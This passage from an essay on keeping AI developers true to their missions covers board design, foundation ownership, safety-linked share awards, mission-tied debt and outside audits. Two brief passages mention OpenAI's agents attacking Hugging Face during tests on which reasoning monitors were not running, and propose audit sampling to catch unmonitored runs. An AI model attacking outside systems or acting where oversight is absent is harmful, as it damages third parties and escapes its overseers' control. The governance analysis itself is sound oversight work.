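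Outside groups can also pull an organization away from its mission. Wolf and Mair cite a 1949 study by the sociologist Philip Selznick, which found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency, drifted from its founding ideals as it tried to satisfy powerful interests around it. AI developers also have outside partners, such as cloud suppliers and defense ministries, and these partners are unlikely to remind a developer of the people who don't pay it.

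Well-chosen partners could offset some of a developer's dependence on capital, because managers would regularly have to face people who want something other than a return. Anthropic's annual public benefit report could end up like Beta's reports if outsiders only read it, so the company would have to give them a share in the work. For example, hospitals that have suffered AI-assisted attacks could help design the tests of a new model's hacking abilities and see the results before release. Such partners should not depend on the developer for grants or free computing, or they may hesitate to criticize it.

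### Protected seats on the board

If a board includes people from both charities and business, someone is likely to notice when the organization neglects its social or commercial goals. But such boards also quarrel, and Wolf and Mair cite studies in which diversity split boards into factions and weakened their decisions.

*An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2023) compared five work-integration enterprises with mixed boards over time. It concluded that a mixed board needs rules that protect each side's seats, and leaders who help directors understand one another and stay in contact with senior managers. The two sides don't need equal numbers. An earlier version of the research, *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises* (Pache and colleagues, 2019), described boards on which one side held a stable majority but systematically considered the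 minority's views.

Stanford Social Innovation Review describes how this worked at IDEES, a French enterprise that provides temporary workers and has a structure similar to OpenAI's. Its chair, Pierre Choux, met directors individually between board meetings and explained each side's views to the other. He also invited senior managers to present their projects to the board. These details make the advice easy to follow, but five cases can't show how much the meetings contributed. Directors may just get on better when an enterprise is doing well.

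Pache applies the findings to OpenAI. She says its board in 2023 had some directors who championed the mission and others who championed the business, but nothing protected either group's seats. When the mission directors dismissed Sam Altman, the business directors were able to remove them with the employees' help. Her account assumes the dispute was about money and mission, which is still contested.

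The directors lost because most of the staff threatened to leave, so protected seats might not have changed the outcome. Closer contact with employees would probably have helped more. The directors could have learned how the staff would react, and the staff might have heard the reasons for the dismissal from people they knew.

These measures address changes in who holds power within an organization. To adopt them, OpenAI would have to reserve board seats for people with expertise in AI safety and let someone other than its managers fill those seats when they become vacant. Anthropic's trust already secures some board seats, but its trustees still rely on managers for information.

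Choux's habit of inviting senior managers would also be too narrow for an AI developer, because the first people to notice a problem may be much more junior. OpenAI's security responders spotted suspicious activity weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Such a warning would be more likely to reach directors if they heard from a few engineers at every meeting, without executives present.

### Companies that belong to foundations

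OpenAI's arrangement is unusual in the United States but common in northern Europe, where foundations control many ordinary businesses. Hwang and Lund mention Rolex, IKEA and the brewer Carlsberg. They report that in Denmark about 1,400 such foundations account for 5% to 10% of economic activity and roughly half of all research and development.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that have other kinds of owner. It found that the foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, had less debt and survived longer. Research on such companies generally finds that they are about as profitable as others, but grow more slowly and take fewer risks.

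These findings come from comparisons between many companies, which makes them stronger than most of the evidence on social enterprises. But a founder can leave a company to a foundation only if the company has survived that long, so some of the difference may have existed before the foundation took ownership. Thomsen and colleagues also disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations had helped fund the research. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

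The study measures stability and long-term behavior, not whether a company keeps to a social purpose. A foundation that exists to preserve a brewery has fulfilled its purpose if the brewery lasts a century. OpenAI's mission might one day require it to delay its best product or help a rival, and a foundation that is good at keeping its company alive could handle such a decision badly.

A foundation's purpose may also have little to do with its company's business. For example, a trust that supports a school for poor children controls the American chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company so that the school would depend less on one investment. It gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale and local people protested. The trustees could reasonably say that the sale would have served their purpose, which was to support the school.

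*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws two further lessons from this research. Some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the managers from being swayed by profit. Companies also seem to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI has little separation, since most of its Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Harvard chapter argues that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to feel like owners, because their terms last only a year.

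Foundation ownership protects a company from shareholders who might sell it or demand faster growth, but not from its own need for capital. To resemble the Danish companies, an AI developer would have to separate its boards, borrow much less and accept slower growth. OpenAI and Anthropic, with their enormous spending commitments, are far from that model. A developer that followed it would probably fall behind its competitors.

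### Share awards tied to safety

The Harvard chapter suggests changing what employees gain from risk. Many companies already tie executives' pay to goals such as lower carbon emissions. An AI developer could similarly promise its staff shares after three years, with more if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

For this to work, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from a higher share price. Suppose an engineer is due 1,000 shares, which will be worth $100 each if the company is careful and $150 if it is reckless. If she loses 20% of the award for recklessness, her remaining 800 shares are worth $120,000, which is still more than the $100,000 she would get if the company were careful. Caution leaves her better off only if the penalty exceeds a third of the award.

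The number of shares she already owns also matters. If she has 4,000 that nobody can take back, she ends up with $600,000 under the reckless plan even after losing the whole award, compared with $500,000 under the careful one. Safety-linked awards would therefore do little to restrain long-serving employees, who often have the most influence. The company would have to start such awards early or make them very large.

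Whoever measures safety would decide how much everyone gets paid, and safety is hard to measure. A board that had itself drifted could set easy goals, so the chapter recommends an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's trust, instead. An award that shrinks after accidents also gives employees a reason to hide them. It would be better to reward employees for reporting problems and penalize them only for problems they conceal.

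Another difficulty is that some failures, such as biased answers, show up within three years, but the worst dangers may take much longer to appear. If the company delayed the awards for a decade, it would struggle to recruit because competitors could offer the same people shares with fewer conditions.

### Debt tied to the mission

The chapter also describes two kinds of debt that could help a company pay its staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares, which would address both capital dependence and staff shareholding. With a "corporate social responsibility bond", the company repays the lender only if it misses its social goals. The bond is in effect a refundable donation for lenders who care about the mission, but it gives lenders who care only about money a reason to hope the company misses those goals.

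The other kind, "flexible low yield paper" or FLY paper, is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose a company with 100 million shares borrows $200 million at 2% interest when an ordinary lender would charge 7%, saving $10 million a year. In return, the lenders will receive 50 million new shares if the company abandons its mission. Abandoning it would raise the value of the business from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

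| | Keeps its mission | Abandons it, with an ordinary loan | Abandons it, with FLY paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the business | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Debt | $200 million | $200 million | None |
| Value of all shares | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Number of shares | 100 million | 100 million | 150 million |
| Value per share | $10 | $13 | $10 |

With an ordinary loan, the existing shareholders gain $3 a share by abandoning the mission. With FLY paper they gain nothing, because the loan converts into shares that give the lenders a third of the company. But if abandoning the mission would make the business worth $2.4 billion, each share would be worth $16 even after the conversion. The loan would have to convert into 140 million shares to remove that temptation.

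The main obstacle is finding people willing to lend. In this example the loan equals a fifth of the value of the shares. At that ratio, a company worth $1.25 trillion, as OpenAI recently was, would have to borrow $250 billion. Lenders who accepted interest five percentage points below the market rate would give up $12.5 billion a year, about 300 times what the OpenAI Foundation awarded in grants in 2025. A smaller loan could carry a right to the same number of shares, but its lenders would then make a fortune if the company abandoned its mission.

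The chapter points out that private companies can't sell such debt to the general public, many of whom might accept a lower return. That objection no longer applies to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. But ordinary savers would still have to give up income, and nobody knows how many would. Anthropic would also need to define abandonment precisely enough for a court to recognize it. "Releasing a model without the outside tests listed in this contract" might be precise enough, but "ceasing to benefit humanity" would be too vague.

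### Outside auditors

AI developers are about to try a more familiar safeguard, the outside audit. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

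Battilana describes one outside check on social enterprises, B Corp certification, which the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that score well enough on their treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment. Companies must requalify every two years and accept periodic independent audits. She cites research on 46 companies that went through certification or seriously considered it. Some then invested more in their social goals, particularly when their founders were open to changing how they saw themselves. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an audit can restrain a company that would prefer to ignore it.

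Audits address vague promises and secrecy, and they could also reduce competitive pressure. A developer may be more willing to spend three months on testing if it knows an auditor will catch rivals that skip theirs. But Microsoft and the Chinese developers are not among the six companies.

An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own rules will also miss one of the main forms of drift, the weakening of those rules. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause training and still passed such an audit. If the minimum standards stop companies from lowering their own requirements, they will therefore matter more than the auditors. Auditors should at least have to report every safety rule that a company has weakened since their last visit.

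Even a simple audit could catch some serious failures. The systems that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a tenth of a company's test runs lacked such monitoring, an auditor who checked 30 runs at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one unmonitored run. The auditor would have to choose the runs, because managers could leave out embarrassing ones.

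For these audits to be useful, a developer would have to give up some control over the auditor. An auditor that managers can hire, pay and dismiss has a reason to be lenient with them. OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust could appoint the auditor and receive its reports directly, which would also give them information that doesn't come from managers. Employees would need written permission to answer the auditor's questions. Without it, some OpenAI staff may prefer to say very little, because the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contacts with an outside evaluator.
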